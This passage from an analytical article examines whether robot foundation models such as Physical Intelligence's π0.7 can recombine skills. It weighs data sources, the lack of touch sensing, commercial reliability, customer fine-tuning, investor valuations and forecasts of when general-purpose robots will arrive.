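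That is still a lot to teach, and Goldberg doubts that other sources can supply the data. Simulation works well for walking and even backflips, but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably extract precise three-dimensional finger movements from it.

π0.7's subgoal images offer a way around the problem with video, because the world model can learn from videos of people without knowing exactly how their fingers moved. This doesn't help when success depends on something a picture can't show, such as how hard to press.

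Goldberg proposes putting robots to work early, using conventional engineering alongside machine learning, and keeping the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Hausman also expects working robots to become the largest source of data. Customers pay for the robots' work, so the cost of collecting the data is "basically negative".

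Recombination matters a great deal to this plan. Ambi has nearly twice as many hours of data as Xiaomi, but almost all of it involves packages. Goldberg reports that sorting packages helped Ambi's robots learn to stack them, a closely related skill. If robots can recombine skills more freely, data from sorting a million packages might also help a robot put away groceries. Otherwise, each business will build a large dataset that is useful mostly to itself.

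### What cameras don't record

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more data of the current kind won't be enough to teach robots dexterity. He points out that speech recognition, image labeling and language models all learned from signals that engineers already knew how to capture and store. Engineers have no comparable way to record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and the recordings used to train robots include almost nothing of what those receptors sense.

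To show how much people depend on touch, Brooks describes a video from a Swedish laboratory. A woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, the same job takes her four times as long, although she can see as well as before.

A model can only combine skills that its data contains. If Brooks is right, skills that depend on touch would be missing from that data however many hours of video a company collected, which would limit what recombination can achieve.

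Brooks directs the argument at humanoid robots with fingers, and it applies less to folding laundry with a simple gripper. He quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force, a plain pinching grip and precision of only one to three centimeters. A robot can also see whether it is holding the cloth. π0.7's most impressive transfer therefore involves a task that suits robots without a sense of touch.

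There is some evidence that existing hardware can do more than Brooks suggests. π0.5, which receives no touch readings, has lit a candle with a match. Hausman argues that robots steered by people could clean a whole house more than ten years ago. He concludes that the hardware was already good enough and only the intelligence was missing. The RoboDojo tests support this for some fairly delicate tasks, where expert operators using the same robots did far better than any model. On those tasks, the models could have improved a lot before they needed better sensors.

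### Is 80% good enough to sell?

Recombining skills usually does not bring general-purpose robots sooner. At the Shanghai forum, Ma Yecheng, a co-founder of Dyna Robotics, said that general models can do many tasks but have little commercial value if their success rate is low. AgiBot reported a success rate of 99.99%, which is what a factory expects, over six days and nearly 65,000 operations on an electronics production line. At that rate, six or seven operations failed, compared with the 13,000 or so that would have failed at 80%.

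However, the AgiBot robots did one highly standardized job, and nobody expects a robot to reach 99.99% on a task it has never seen. Physical Intelligence could reply that recombination only has to provide a better starting point. A robot that can already do a job most of the time should need less data to become reliable. Dyna's experience is encouraging, because 董 says one or two hours of additional data were enough for its robots to do repetitive work such as cutting celery and stacking cups.

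A robot can also earn money before it is fully reliable if people help it. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a robot that packed orders in a customer's warehouse for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of time, the robot needed about 17 minutes of help in eight hours, and one person could in theory look after 27 such robots. If each robot needed help a fifth of the time, one person could look after only five, and fewer in practice because some would need help at the same moment.

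This works in a warehouse, where mistakes have minor consequences and staff are available, but it is harder in a home, where a remote helper would see into someone's kitchen. Hausman listed privacy, safety and the need for generalization as reasons homes may not be the best place to start.

### What customers do with the models

The hosted service Physical Intelligence opened in October 2026 gives some idea of how far recombination has come in practice. Physical Intelligence lists almost 20 companies that have worked with its models. Actor used one to run a wheel loader in Utah with nobody in the cab, scooping up material and loading it into a dump truck. Weave folds laundry, Ultra packs online orders, and the food businesses include Chef Robotics and CloudChef. Almond makes a two-armed robot called Axol. After four days of work with the service, the company had Axol smooth the edges of parts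 for the robot's own assembly.

To get their robots working, these companies collected demonstrations, fine-tuned a model, tested it and used the failures to decide what to record next, rather than relying on a well-worded instruction. Robotics teams followed much the same procedure before π0.7, except that someone else now handles the training and computing.

The evidence doesn't show that recombination has failed. A wheel loader is very different from the robots in the π0.7 paper, and the model had trained on at least some data from each of those robots. Customers also want reliable work, and fine-tuning is a sensible way to get it even from a model that can already do the task fairly well. The practice so far fits a weaker version of the company's argument, that a general model reduces the data needed for each job but doesn't eliminate it. Almond's four days are a promising sign. A better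 test would be whether similar jobs require fewer hours of demonstrations with each new model, as they should if recombination is improving.

Earlier results from Weave and Ultra show that customers' recordings can improve the general model. Both companies used fine-tuned versions of π0.6. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's laundry data to the model's pretraining, Weave's robots missed 42% fewer grasps and needed half as many interventions per load. Ultra's data led its robots to pack more items per hour.

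In each case, though, a company's data helped with that company's own task. The economic argument holds only if the data also helps with other tasks. Physical Intelligence could test this by adding only Weave's laundry recordings to pretraining and measuring whether Ultra's robots got better at packing soft items. If they did, every new customer would make the service more useful to the rest, and Physical Intelligence would have a strong advantage over anyone building a robot for a single job.

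### What investors and researchers expect

Investors are already paying for that possibility. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported that the company raised $600 million in November 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) reported that by late March 2026 it was discussing another $1 billion at a valuation above $11 billion. It later raised money at a valuation of $11.5 billion, and in October it was in talks to raise more at about $20 billion. Dina reports that it was seeking at least $1 billion and that the hosted service had increased investors' interest.

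These numbers measure expectations. The valuation roughly doubled in talks three weeks before the company announced π0.7, so the published results can't have caused that increase, although investors may have seen some of them in private. People familiar with the October talks said the company had no revenue yet. Skild AI, a rival valued at $14 billion in January, reported in September that its annualized sales had passed $100 million. For now, the "basically negative" cost of data from working robots applies more to customers like Ultra, whose robots earn money, than to Physical Intelligence.

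Researchers disagree about how long general-purpose robots will take. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang called the remaining work a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Six months later, Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In the reprinted interview, Levine declined to give a date but said progress had been faster than expected.

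At the Shanghai forum, six speakers predicted that robots would have their "ChatGPT moment" in two to five years. Yao defined this as the point when robots can follow open-ended instructions and do everyday tasks without special training. A Physical Intelligence researcher said four to five years, and added that they would have said ten before joining the company. All six speakers work on the technology, and most have a company to promote.

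Comparisons with language models give similar dates. Lee likens RT-2, from 2023, to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and notes that capable software agents came five years after GPT-3. The same interval would put capable robots in 2028. Levine compares the surprise of π0.7 to the surprise in 2019 when GPT-2 wrote a story about unicorns in the Andes. Capable agents came six years after GPT-2, and the same interval after π0.7 would end in 2032. Neither comparison is a forecast, since robots may develop faster or slower than chatbots did.

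Yao's prediction of two years was the shortest, and it depends mainly on data. A company starting with a dataset the size of Dyna's would have to double it about every 2.7 months to reach 100 million hours by July 2028. If data grows more slowly, robots can meet Yao's date only by learning more from each hour, which recombination is supposed to make possible.
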